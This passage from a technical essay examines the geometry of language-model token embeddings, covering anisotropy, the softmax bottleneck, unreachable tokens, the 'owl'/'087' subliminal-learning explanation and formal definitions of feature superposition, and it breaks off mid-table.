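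The paper also describes GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model, excluding SmolLM2. That figure compares the lengths of the centroids, and GPT-OSS-120B's centroid has a length of about 22. But since its mean overlap is 0.05, its token vectors must be roughly 100 units long. Relative to the length of each model's token vectors, its centroid is about a third as long as SmolLM2's. This is why the procedure starts by recording the lengths.

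The kind of vector measured also matters. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) reports mean overlaps between 0.45 and 0.81 for the vocabularies of four text-embedding models, which turn whole passages into vectors. The paper discusses these figures as evidence about the models' "context embedding space", so they may describe vectors the network has already processed rather than the rows of an embedding matrix.

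### Frequency, rare tokens and meaning

How often a token occurs affects both the length and the direction of its vector. *Evade the Trap of Mediocrity* (2022) found that common words tend to have shorter vectors, with word frequency accounting for about 84 percent of the variation in the reciprocal of length. It also found that common words cluster together, which affects the overlap. The effect on length, which does not change the overlap, depends on the optimiser. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also found that more common tokens had shorter vectors with standard Adam, but longer ones with Coupled Adam.

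Rare tokens can affect the whole embedding table. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) tested this by freezing the vectors of rare tokens until chosen points in training and tracking the spread of both rare and common token vectors. It concluded that the gradients of rare tokens drive the uneven spread, which agrees with the account based on Adam.

Some tokens almost never occur in the training text. In GPT-J, about 1,000 tokens lie unusually close to the centroid, some within 0.06 of it. They include " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " petertodd", known as glitch tokens because the model often fails to repeat them when asked. *Mapping the semantic void* reports a consensus that such vectors moved very little from their random starting values. A token with the shared offset and almost no remainder would lie near the centroid.

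Before centring, such a token overlaps with a typical token by about 0.86, compared with 0.74 for two typical tokens. After centring, what remains of its vector may be only 0.06 units long, and scaling that to length 1 gives the token as much weight as a well-trained one. Anyone repeating the measurement should recheck the row lengths after centring and report results with and without the shortest rows.

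Tokens with similar uses also tend to have similar vectors. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) gives a theoretical reason. If training continues long enough, the directions of the word vectors come to depend more on which words occur in each context than on how often they occur there. Words that can follow the same contexts therefore have vectors that point in similar directions.

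In the six recent models, a token's closest neighbours are mostly the same word written differently. After centring, the five nearest neighbours of "run" in Llama 3.2 1B are all variants such as "Run" and ".run", while "running" and "runner" do not appear. Across the six models, "run" and "RUN" have an overlap of about 0.5.

This kind of similarity barely changes the average overlap. If every token in Llama 3.2 1B had ten neighbours with an overlap of 0.5 and was otherwise random, the root-mean-square overlap would rise only from 0.0221 to 0.0225, because ten tokens are so few out of 128,256. Listing the nearest neighbours of a few hundred tokens, in both the trained table and the random control, will reveal the similarity.

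### Do the tokens lie on a smooth surface?

Overlap compares two tokens at a time. Many analyses assume that data lie on or near a manifold, a shape that looks flat at close range and has the same number of dimensions around every point, like the surface of a globe. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested that assumption on the input embedding tables of four models.

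For each token, the test counts how many others lie within a distance r as r increases. On a flat sheet, doubling r quadruples the count, while in a solid block it multiplies the count by eight. Plotted against r on logarithmic axes, the count forms a straight line whose slope is the local dimension. A significant change of slope is evidence that the embeddings do not lie on a manifold.

They also tested a more permissive shape called a fibre bundle, which can have different dimensions at different scales. A narrow strip of paper, for example, looks two-dimensional up close but one-dimensional from further away. The slope for a fibre bundle can fall as r grows but never rise, so a significant rise is evidence against this shape. Both tests used a significance threshold of 0.001.

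| Model | V | d | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Tokens rejecting a fibre bundle | Median local dimension at small r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 768 | 68 | 19 | 389 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 4,096 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 4,096 | 40 | 3 | 48 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 4,096 | 54 | 0 | 108 |

A single irregular point rules out a manifold, so Robinson and colleagues conclude that none of the four tables is one, at least without very sharp curvature. The test rejects only about one token in a thousand, which is also the false-alarm rate expected from a threshold of 0.001 without a correction for multiple testing. They state that their p-values include this correction. Even without it, a few irregular tokens per model would be hard to attribute to chance, because the smallest p-value in each model is between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, while the smallest of 50,000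 chance results would usually be around 2 × 10⁻⁵. The full counts do depend on the correction, and running the test on random tables of the same shape would help to check them.

The tests also depend on a maximum radius, which the researchers chose by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. If that radius is too large, a smooth but sharply curved surface could still fit the data. The researchers predict that models will give less stable answers to prompts containing irregular tokens, but they leave testing this to future work.

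The median local dimension is 4,096 for Llemma's token embeddings and 48 for Mistral's. Vocabulary size V and width d cannot explain the difference, because the two models have identical sets of tokens and the same width. A shared offset cannot explain it either, because adding the same vector to every token embedding leaves all distances unchanged.

Feature superposition could produce an irregular shape. If each token vector were a sum of a few features, the vectors would lie on many flat pieces that meet at edges, and the local dimension would vary. But the local dimension would also vary in a mixture of tight clusters and scattered points. Robinson and colleagues note that rejecting a smooth shape does not identify the actual shape.

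### The same overlap from different features

The average overlap reveals little about features, as three artificial tables with GPT-2 small's V and d show. In the first, every token is a random direction with no features behind it, and the root-mean-square overlap is 0.036. In the second, every token is the sum of three features from 5,000 random directions, so there are far more features than dimensions, and the overlap is about 0.039. In the third, every token is the sum of three features from 500 perpendicular directions. This table has fewer features than dimensions, so there is no superposition, and the overlap is about 0.045.

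The three values differ, but a trained table could have any of them for other reasons. Moderately uneven singular values would raise the first table's overlap to 0.039 or 0.045 without adding any features, and a shared offset could raise it much further. The full list of overlaps contains more information than an average, since it determines the token vectors up to a rotation or reflection. Finding features in that list means looking for a small set of directions that can be used to rebuild the individual vectors, and an average over pairs doesn't contain enough information to do this.

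## Checking what the size mismatch does to next-token prediction

Overlap between token embeddings causes no problem when the model looks one of them up. But at the output, the model has to produce V scores from only d numbers, so it can't produce some combinations of scores.

### The softmax bottleneck

The smallest example has one dimension and three tokens. Let the token vectors be the numbers 1, 0 and −1. The final vector is also a single number, h, so the scores are h, 0 and −h. With h = 1, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For any h, the square of the middle token's probability equals the product of the other two, so no h can give probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 or make the middle token the most likely of the three.

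Training can move the three numbers, but one will always lie between the other two or equal one of them. So a one-dimensional model can't learn a language in which each of three tokens has a probability of 0.8 in a different context. A second dimension solves the problem because the three vectors can then point 120 degrees apart.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, worked out the general case. In the notation used here, their argument goes as follows:

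1. Take N contexts and stack their final vectors as the rows of an N-by-d matrix H. With U as the unembedding matrix, the scores of all tokens in all contexts are the entries of HUᵀ, which has rank at most d.
2. The logarithm of a token's probability is its score minus log Σ_j exp(s_j). That second term is the same for every token in a context, so taking log-probabilities subtracts one number from each whole row. This can raise the rank by at most 1.
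3. The model's matrix of log-probabilities therefore has rank at most d + 1. If the true matrix for the language has a higher rank, the model must get at least one context wrong, however good its other layers are.

This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. In the one-dimensional example it is 2, while the language with three contexts has a matrix of rank 3. For GPT-2 small the limit is 769, but a matrix of log-probabilities over its vocabulary could have rank up to 50,257.

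The derivation doesn't refer to features. GPT-2 small's rank limit is 769 however many features it represents, so measuring the rank of a model's log-probabilities can't show whether the model has more features than dimensions.

### Does language need the higher rank?

The bottleneck only matters if the true matrix has a high rank. Yang and colleagues hypothesized that it does, because nobody has access to the true distribution of a language. One reason they gave was that the next word can depend on context in subtle ways. For example, after "north", the word "korea" is likely in an article on international politics and unlikely in a textbook on US history.

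They also built a model that avoids the limit by computing several softmax distributions from several final vectors and averaging the probabilities. Because the averaging comes after the exponentials, the rank argument no longer applies. On a small collection of news text with a vocabulary of 10,000, an ordinary model of width 400 produced a matrix of rank 400, while the mixture produced one of rank 9,981 with a width of only 280.

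The mixture also predicted better, with a perplexity of 55.97 on the test text, compared with 57.55 for a control that averaged the final vectors before a single softmax and so was still subject to the rank limit. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. In character-level modelling, where the vocabulary is too small for the limit to matter, the mixture did not improve predictions.

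These results fit the hypothesis, but small changes to a matrix can greatly change its exact rank. Adding a little random noise to a matrix of rank 10 gives it full rank while hardly changing any entry. The practical question is how closely a model of width d can approximate the true probabilities.

In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) tested this on the Pythia models, whose training data are public. For about 84,000 strings from that data, Izzo counted which tokens came next and how often, then fitted a table of output vectors and one free final vector per string. The vectors had a width of 2,560, the same as in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The fit came far closer to the counts than any trained Pythia model did, including the largest, so something other than the rank limit caused the models' larger errors on these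 strings.

The comparison favours the fit, which had to cover only 84,000 strings, while the trained models made about 300 billion predictions during training. Izzo points out that these strings together occur about 254 billion times in the data, but leaves open whether the fit would still be good with a larger sample.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect little harm to predictions of the most likely tokens. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that with two or more dimensions, some output table can give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, whatever the vocabulary size. The circle of 50,257 tokens from earlier shows how. If h points at the right token, that token's probability rises from 1/V towards 1 as h grows from length zero, so some length gives the probability wanted. The other tokens' probabilities are less accurate, because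 most of the remaining probability goes to the right token's neighbours on the circle, whether or not they make sense.

That result applies to a table built for the purpose. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, show that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of the top tokens. They question whether the bottleneck significantly limits current models. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), however, describes the bottleneck as partly impeding models in practice, and cites Basri and Jacobs, among others, for that claim.

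### Tokens that can never come first

In the one-dimensional example, the middle token could never have the highest score, and the same can happen in any number of dimensions. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) prove in *Stolen Probability* that a token whose vector lies inside the hull of the others can never be the model's top prediction.

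The reason takes one line. A vector inside the hull is a weighted average of other token vectors,

u_k = Σ_j a_j u_j, where the weights a_j are positive or zero and add up to 1.

Taking the dot product with h shows that token k's score is the same weighted average of the other tokens' scores, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Some other token therefore always has at least the same probability, and token k can never get more than 50 percent. If "America" were such a token, the model could not confidently predict it after "the United States of".

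Demeter and colleagues looked for such words in small LSTMs, an older type of language model, with widths of 50, 100 and 200. In one design, they found 6,155, 5,205 and 2,064 respectively. These counts are only a rough guide because the search was approximate and they set its tolerance to pick out at least 1,000 words. The difference in predicted probabilities is more informative. At width 200, the 500 inside words with the highest peak probabilities on the training text had an average peak of 0.1 percent, compared with 99 percent for the top 500 other words.

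Large modern models seem almost free of the problem. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test. Token k can come first if some h satisfies

(u_i − u_k) · h < 0 for every other token i,

and standard optimisation software can either find such an h or prove that none exists. Their version also handles models that add a fixed bonus to each token's score, which can rescue a token inside the hull.

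| Models tested | Number of models | Models with unreachable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, including GPT-2 and BERT | 7 | 0 |
| Translation models from Helsinki NLP | 32 | 13 |
| Other translation models | 111 | 0 |

The 13 affected models had a little over 400 unreachable tokens in total. Most were single characters or garbled text, and only two were recognisable word stems, "erecti" and a Russian stem meaning "preliminary". Both stems were rare in the training data because the tokeniser usually splits the words that contain them differently. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same code found no unreachable tokens in two more transformer language models.

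For most tokens in the language models, the exact test was unnecessary. Grivas and colleagues first set h equal to the token's own vector, and if another token scored higher, they reflected h across the boundary between the two tokens. This took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. The test does not check whether the network ever produces the h it finds, so a token can pass and still be very hard to elicit.

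The size mismatch alone explains little of why some tokens are unreachable, meaning they can never be ranked first. With random vectors for 10,000 tokens, Grivas and colleagues expect no unreachable tokens once the width exceeds about 30, which is more than 300 tokens per dimension. If the vectors lie on a circle, all 50,257 tokens can rank first with only two dimensions. Demeter and colleagues accordingly attribute unreachable tokens to how the vectors are arranged.

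V and d determine how many rankings of the tokens a model can produce, as long as the vectors are in no special position. For example, four tokens have 24 possible orders from most to least likely, but a model with two dimensions can produce only 12 of them. That number is the same before and after training, though training determines which 12 orders the model can produce.

### Learning through a narrow output

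Godey and Artzi argue that the main harm comes during training. After each prediction, the correct token's score should rise and the others should fall. These desired changes form a list of V numbers, but multiplying by the unembedding matrix reduces the list to d numbers before it reaches the layers below the output.

In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, Godey and Artzi found that the part lost in this reduction was 95 to 99 percent as long as the whole list. The lengths of perpendicular parts combine by their squares, so the part that gets through is 14 to 31 percent as long as the whole. With a random output matrix, that fraction would be about sqrt(d/V), which is 12 percent for GPT-2 small and 29 percent for Pythia 6.9B. The two sizes would therefore produce most of the loss without any training.

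To see whether the loss does harm, they trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer. After 700 million tokens of text, the model with rank 4,096 performed as well as the model with rank 32 did after 11 billion.

A low-rank output layer restricts both the predictions and the training signal, so this experiment can't separate the two effects. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated them by keeping the full output layer and reducing only the rank of the signal sent back to the lower layers. Halving the signal's rank raised the loss (the prediction error that training minimises) by 0.06, while halving the rank of the output layer itself raised it by 0.18. The part of the signal that never reaches the lower layers still updates the output table. When Murugan removed that part from the update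 in a smaller model, the loss rose by 0.63.

The two papers also disagree about a made-up language in which each text repeats a single token. Godey and Artzi found that a model of width 576 learned it easily with a small vocabulary but failed with 131,072 tokens, even though weights that solve the task exist. Murugan calculates that, with the larger vocabulary, each token appeared in only about five texts, repeated 64 times in each. He then tested a much simpler model on a slightly different task, giving every token 128 occurrences. The model reached 100 percent accuracy when those occurrences were spread across 128 texts, but only 27 percent when they came from two texts with 64 each.

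In his most direct test of vocabulary size, Murugan kept the text and the width of 32 fixed and added output tokens that were never correct. Increasing the outputs from 256 to 4,096 raised the loss from 2.259 to 2.264, well within the noise, so a large V/d is not enough by itself to make learning harder. His largest model has only 2.26 million parameters, and he did the work with an AI coding assistant, so the results may not carry over to models a thousand times larger.

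### "Owl" and "087"

The claims so far have used the mismatch to work out which predictions are possible. Some researchers have also used it to explain subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait by training on data the teacher generated, even though the data seem unrelated to the trait. In the best-known example, a teacher instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

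Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, trace this to the size mismatch. Because V exceeds d, they argue, the tokens' directions can't all be perpendicular, so some interference is inevitable. Some pairs of tokens therefore become "entangled" in the unembedding matrix, and raising the probability of one raises that of the other. On this account, a teacher that favours "owl" also produces "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns this higher rate of "087" comes to favour "owl" as well.

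Their evidence comes mostly from Qwen2.5 7B, an open model:

- They told the model to love owls, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the number with the highest probability. It was "087".
- They then told the model to love the number 087 and asked the same question. "Owl" rose from 1 percent to one of the five likeliest answers. Loving the number 23 raised "cat" from 1 to 90 percent.
- This kind of prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning had worked for 7. Bears, cats and penguins succeeded with both methods, and bulls, dogs and lions failed with both.
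- For most animals, the numbers linked to the animal were more frequent in that animal's training lists than in the lists for other animals.

In a different model, GPT-4.1 nano, they stopped the teacher from choosing any token with a probability below 5 percent. The success rate for owls fell from 60 to about 28 percent. They concluded that unlikely tokens contribute to the effect but do not fully explain it.

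The prompting results show a link between certain numbers and certain animals somewhere in the model, but they don't show that the link comes from V being larger than d. In a model a few thousand dimensions wide, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.02. Suppose the instruction moves the final vector along the direction of "owl" and raises that token's score by 5. A token whose vector has the same length and an overlap of 0.02 with "owl" gains 0.1, which makes it about 10 percent more likely relative to a token perpendicular to "owl". Among a thousand number tokens with random directions, the closest to "owl" would overlap by about 0.065 and become about 38 percent more likely.

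Shifts of that size might have a detectable effect across the 30,000 numbers in a training set, so accidental entanglement is possible. But a random table with fewer tokens than dimensions would produce the same shifts, because the typical overlap between random directions depends only on the number of dimensions, d. If "owl" and "087" overlap by much more than is typical for random directions, the overlap comes from training rather than the vocabulary size.

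Zur and colleagues identified the linked numbers from the model's output probabilities and did not report how much the token vectors overlap. A number can become more likely for reasons unrelated to that overlap, since earlier layers can add a component for "087" directly to the final vector. The prompting experiment is an even less direct test of the unembedding matrix. The number appears in the instructions and the animal in a later answer, so the influence passes through every layer, while the softmax bottleneck concerns scores at one position.

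Readers of the post suggested more direct checks. One was to ask the model to repeat the word "owl" and see whether "087" has a raised probability at that same position. Another was to compare the overlap between "owl" and "087" with the overlap between "owl" and other numbers. Readers also noted that in the original paper on subliminal learning, shuffling the numbers within or across the teacher's answers greatly weakened the effect, even though it left the overall frequency of each number unchanged. If individual numbers carried the preference, shuffling should have made little difference.

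### Later tests of the explanation

One independent researcher looked for entanglement inside Llama 3.2 1B with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer to show which tokens score highest at that point. The study compared a model told to love an animal with one given neutral instructions, for ten animals and the five numbers most strongly linked to each. The difference in the animal's score grew steadily through the layers, with a mean slope of 0.18. The difference in the numbers' scores barely changed, with a mean slope of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.04.

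The researcher also noticed that most of the change in the numbers' scores depended on the animal and was similar for all numbers. A shift that all numbers share leaves their relative probabilities the same, so it could not mark a list as coming from an owl-lover. The "entangled" numbers may have been chosen only because noise put them at the upper end of the spread. The researcher did this work in one night and calls it suggestive, not conclusive. The researcher also assumed that tokens entangled in the 8-billion-parameter model would be entangled in the smaller one.

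A 2026 ICLR paper concluded more firmly that subliminal learning does not need global token entanglement. It attributes the effect mainly to "divergence tokens", the rare points in the data where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of the student's training removed most of the effect.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) locates the signal in a different place, the fixed markers that frame each turn of a chat. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. With an empty system prompt, switching on the additions only at these markers was enough to reproduce the student's preference. Switching them off at the markers removed it. The paper describes the effect as noisy and very sensitive to context.

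*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that entanglement in the unembedding matrix can still transmit a preference. The experiment varied the overlap directly by training one student, then replacing the preferred token's output row with each of 27 substitutes while keeping the rest of the network fixed. The more a substitute overlapped with the average of the preferred token's nearest neighbours, the more training had raised its score, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The paper does not claim that this is the main route for preferences like the love of owls, and it acknowledges that divergence tokens may matter more for those.

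When the preferred token was a digit, 36 of its 40 nearest neighbours were other numbers. Any trained embedding table shows this learned similarity between related tokens. Substituting a random direction, which overlaps with the neighbours only by chance, transmitted nothing.

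## Stating the superposition claim so that it can fail

Unlike vocabulary overcompleteness, feature superposition is a claim about what a model learned, so some possible model ought to contradict it. Short statements of the hypothesis often don't make clear what that model would look like. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, puts it as m ≫ d, or far more features than dimensions, and adds that for large language models this is still a hypothesis and not an established fact. But the usual case for the hypothesis also depends on sparsity, on small overlaps and on reading the features back. Spelled out, it has five parts:

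1. The model's internal vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. This is false if the vector for two properties together is far from the sum of their separate contributions.
2. Only a few features are active at once. This is false if most features are present in most inputs.
3. There are more features than dimensions (m > d). GPT-2 small would need at least 769.
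4. The directions are nearly perpendicular. This is false if related features share a direction, or if some directions are opposites.
5. A decoder can read each feature back from the vector. This is false if the features blur together so much that no reasonable method recovers them.

Evidence for one part of the claim rarely supports the others. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested the first part on a vision transformer, a network that turns images into vectors. They added the vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the vector for a picture of both. Across ten further examples, the sums were significantly closer to the combined pictures' vectors than the two separate vectors were to each other. Adding the pictures' pixels showed no such effect, so the additivity came from the network.

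They use Smolensky's 1990 definition of superposition, which requires only that the vector for two things together equal the sum of their separate vectors. It places no condition on m and d, so a model with ten features in 768 dimensions could satisfy it.

How many active features count as "a few" depends on the width, d. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) considers a decoder that only has to identify which features are active. The number active at once can be of the order of √d if the decoder must succeed for every combination of features, or of the order of d if it may fail on a small share of random combinations. For GPT-2 small, √d is about 28, but this is not an exact limit because the results give only how the number grows with d.

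### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could learn to store more features than it has dimensions. They used artificial features, so that they would know the right answer. In the notation used here, the model works as follows:

1. The input x is a list of m numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1.
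2. The model compresses the input to d numbers, h = Wx. Column i of the matrix W, written W_i, is the direction of feature i.
3. It reads the features back with x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). This takes the dot product of h with every direction, adds an adjustable number b_i (the bias) to each result, and sets negative values to zero.
4. The loss is the sum of I_i (x_i − x'_i)² over all features and inputs, where I_i is the importance of feature i.

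Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss. With five features of different importance and two dimensions, what the model learned depended on the sparsity. When every feature was always active, it gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions and dropped the fifth. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

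Sparsity reduces the interference caused by sharing dimensions because fewer inputs activate several features at once. Two or more of the five features are active in 26 percent of inputs at 80 percent sparsity, but in only 8 percent at 90 percent sparsity.

The ReLU matters just as much. Suppose that only feature i is active, at strength 1. In a model without the ReLU, its effect on the reading of feature j adds (W_i · W_j)² to the loss, before weighting by importance, so positive and negative overlaps are equally costly. Such a model never benefits from storing more than d features, and it keeps the d most important ones at any sparsity. With the ReLU, the cost becomes

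ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)²

and a negative overlap is free. This is why opposite pairs work: if one member is active, the reading for the other is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero.

In a pentagon, each direction overlaps by −0.81 with two others and by 0.31 with its two neighbours. Cancelling the positive overlaps requires a negative bias. Directions with a squared length of about 1.45 and a bias of −0.45 recover any single feature of strength 1 exactly, but the same bias weakens fainter features, so one of strength 0.5 is recovered as 0.28.

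Larger versions behaved similarly. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the number of dimensions per stored feature plateaued at 1 and at 1/2 as sparsity rose, where 1/2 corresponds to features stored in opposite pairs. Doubling the width doubled the number of features stored. The researchers suspect that the neat geometric shapes are partly specific to the toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that when features are independent, equally likely and rare, storing only as many as there are dimensions is never optimal, because the benefit of storing a few more outweighs the harm.

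These experiments show that training can produce superposition when the data contain more than d sparse, useful features. They don't show that language contains such features, because Elhage and colleagues chose m and S themselves. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses a similar toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, where superposition can be measured exactly only because the true features are known. In a real language model they aren't known, so someone has to propose a list of features before superposition can be measured.

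### A definition that any large vocabulary meets

Elhage and colleagues apply a bare definition of superposition to word embeddings, namely having more features than dimensions. Formally, a representation has superposition if the matrix WᵀW has no inverse. With m features and d dimensions, WᵀW is an m × m matrix of rank at most d, so it has no inverse whenever m exceeds d, whatever numbers W contains.

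The toy model with dense features meets the formal definition if it is read literally, even though the model stores only two features, on perpendicular directions, and drops the other three. To exclude this case, one would have to remove the dropped features from W. If the features are the V tokens, any table with V > d also meets the definition, even a table of random numbers, so the definition is then no stronger than vocabulary overcompleteness.

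### Overlap plus recovery

A stricter definition comes from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, and Shi and colleagues adopt it in their survey of September 2026. It starts from a set of features, a direction for each, and a tolerance ε. The features are in superposition if they meet two conditions:

- Overlap: each feature's direction has a non-zero overlap with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
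- Recovery: a single decoder reads every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε.

A decoder here is any rule that takes the internal vector and returns an estimate g_i of each feature's true value f_i. Its score on feature i is

R²_i = 1 − (average of (f_i − g_i)²) / (variance of f_i)

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means that the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average.

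The overlap condition applies to feature directions, not neurons. If two features have perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, every neuron responds to both features, but this isn't superposition because the directions don't overlap. The condition excludes little in trained networks, where overlaps are almost never exactly zero.

Recovery is the more demanding condition only if the claim limits the decoder. Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no features share one dimension, and feature i adds 2⁻ⁱ to it when active. A decoder can then recover all 1,000 features by reading the binary digits of the total, even if half are active at once. With exact arithmetic and no limit on the decoder, one dimension is enough for any number of features, so recovery alone would reveal almost nothing about the network.

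Shi and colleagues distinguish four classes of decoder: linear maps, linear maps followed by a fixed function such as the ReLU, methods that search for a small set of active features, and arbitrary functions. They define the packing degree as the largest number of features that meet both conditions with a decoder from the chosen class, divided by d. The two conditions can hold for just a few features in a wide space, so a claim of more features than dimensions needs a packing degree above 1.

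For GPT-2 small, a claim in this form might state that a given list contains at least 2,000 overlapping features, each active at fewer than 1 percent of positions. The claim would also require that one linear map followed by a ReLU can read them all from the residual stream after layer 6, with an R² of at least 0.9 on new text. If only 700 features passed, the claim would be false, though a better list might contain more than 768 that pass.

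### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues illustrate the definition with two independent features, f_1 and f_2, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The model stores them in a single number,

h = f_1 − f_2

so their directions are opposite and their overlap is −1.

The ReLU decoder estimates f_1 as ReLU(h) and f_2 as ReLU(−h). If neither feature is active, both estimates are 0. If only the first is active, h is 1 and the estimates are 1 and 0, and if only the second is active, they are 0 and 1. The decoder fails only when both are active, because h is then 0 and both features appear to be absent. That happens with probability p², so the average squared error for each feature is p². Dividing by the variance, p(1 − p), gives

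R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.89 when p is 0.1 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer. For a tolerance of 0.05, the features are in superposition if p is at most about 0.048.

A linear decoder can't do this. The variance of h is twice that of f_1, and the covariance of h with f_1 equals the variance of f_1, so the best linear estimate of f_1 has an R² of exactly 1/2 for any value of p. Making the features rarer doesn't help, because the estimate is off by about a half whenever either feature is active alone.

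A linear probe would score 0.5 on this model, and a researcher might conclude that the model represents both features poorly, even though a ReLU would recover them almost perfectly. Prieto and colleagues say features are in linear superposition if a linear decoder meets the tolerance, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder does.

Sharing the dimension also gives the model a lower total error whenever p is below 1/2. The error is 2p² with sharing, and p if the model stores only f_1 and always outputs 0 for f_2. If it output the average of f_2 instead of 0, the error from storing only f_1 would be a little lower, and sharing would be better only when p is below 1/3.

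This example satisfies the strict definition but not the fourth part of the hypothesis, since opposite directions are as far from perpendicular as possible. Whether features are "nearly perpendicular" therefore has to be measured separately from recovery.

### When features occur together

Features can also fail to be nearly perpendicular because related features point in similar directions. Prieto and colleagues trained a network like the toy model on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, so the features were known and had realistic correlations.

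At a width of 200, the network gave similar directions to words of the same kind, forming clusters of verbs, proper names and sports terms. The clusters weakened at a width of 800 but returned when training penalised large weights. At a width of 1,000, the months formed a circle, with seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with.

In the toy model, overlap between "December" and "Christmas" would cause error. In real text, a passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas, so the overlap pushes the reading for "Christmas" in the right direction. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. In the extreme case, the values of all m features vary within only d dimensions, and a linear decoder can recover every feature exactly, even if the features are not sparse.

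This leaves a loophole in the strict definition. A model that stored temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit along the same direction would meet both conditions, because it would have two features in one dimension, each with an R² of 1. Few people would count these as separate features. Anyone claiming that m exceeds d should therefore also report how strongly the listed features are correlated.

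Words in this experiment are features in a more demanding sense than tokens are in an embedding matrix, because one vector has to record many words at once.

### A thousand tokens without superposed attributes

An embedding table can have many more tokens than dimensions without any superposition of attributes. Suppose each of ten yes-or-no attributes, such as noun or not, plural or not, and capitalised or not, has its own dimension, with a value of +1 or −1. If every combination is one token, the table has V = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tokens in d = 10 dimensions, or about 102 tokens per dimension, compared with 65 in GPT-2 small. The same table serves for input and output.

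The model can distinguish all the tokens because the right one always scores highest. If the final vector h equals a token's row, that token scores 10. Every other token scores 2 less for each attribute on which it differs, so the ten nearest tokens score 8 and the token with every attribute reversed scores −10. The right token's probability is only 0.28, but tripling the length of h raises it to 0.98.

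The token vectors overlap a great deal. Neighbouring tokens have an overlap of 0.8, and every token has an exact opposite. The mean-square overlap over all pairs is

(V − d) / (d(V − 1)) = 1,014 / 10,230 ≈ 0.0991

which is the square of the Welch bound, the lowest value possible for a table of this size. The table reaches it because any two attributes agree on half the tokens and disagree on the other half, which makes the columns perpendicular and spreads the tokens evenly over all ten dimensions.

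The attributes don't overlap, because each has its own axis and its value is the matching entry of the vector. There are ten attributes in ten dimensions, so m equals d. The attributes aren't sparse, because every token has a value for all ten. The token vectors overlap because tokens share attributes, and we can't tell from V being far larger than d whether the attributes are in superposition.

Researchers have built language models with input tables of this kind. Those in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) have about 1.7 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and a width of 2,048. Each token's input vector is its number written as 16 binary digits and repeated 128 times to fill the width. The input vectors therefore occupy at most 16 dimensions, with 3,072 tokens for each dimension used. Sixteen digits would also be enough for GPT-2's vocabulary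 by the rule in *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026), which rounds up the base-2 logarithm of V.

The digits come from arbitrary token numbers, so they have no meaning, unlike "plural". The input table is fixed before training, so it can't contain learned features. *Growing Transformers* (2025), which used 16-digit codes earlier, points out that any richer arrangement of the tokens has to come from the layers above. Those layers could still develop superposition, but the input table would not be evidence of it.

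### The same table with another list of features

The verdict on the ten-attribute table reverses if each token's identity counts as a feature.

| | Attributes as features | Token identities as features |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features, m | 10 | 1,024 |
| Active at once | 10 | 1 |
| Root-mean-square overlap of directions | 0 | 0.31 |
| R² of the best linear decoder | 1 | 0.0098 |
| Decoder that recovers every feature | Linear map | Linear map followed by a ReLU |

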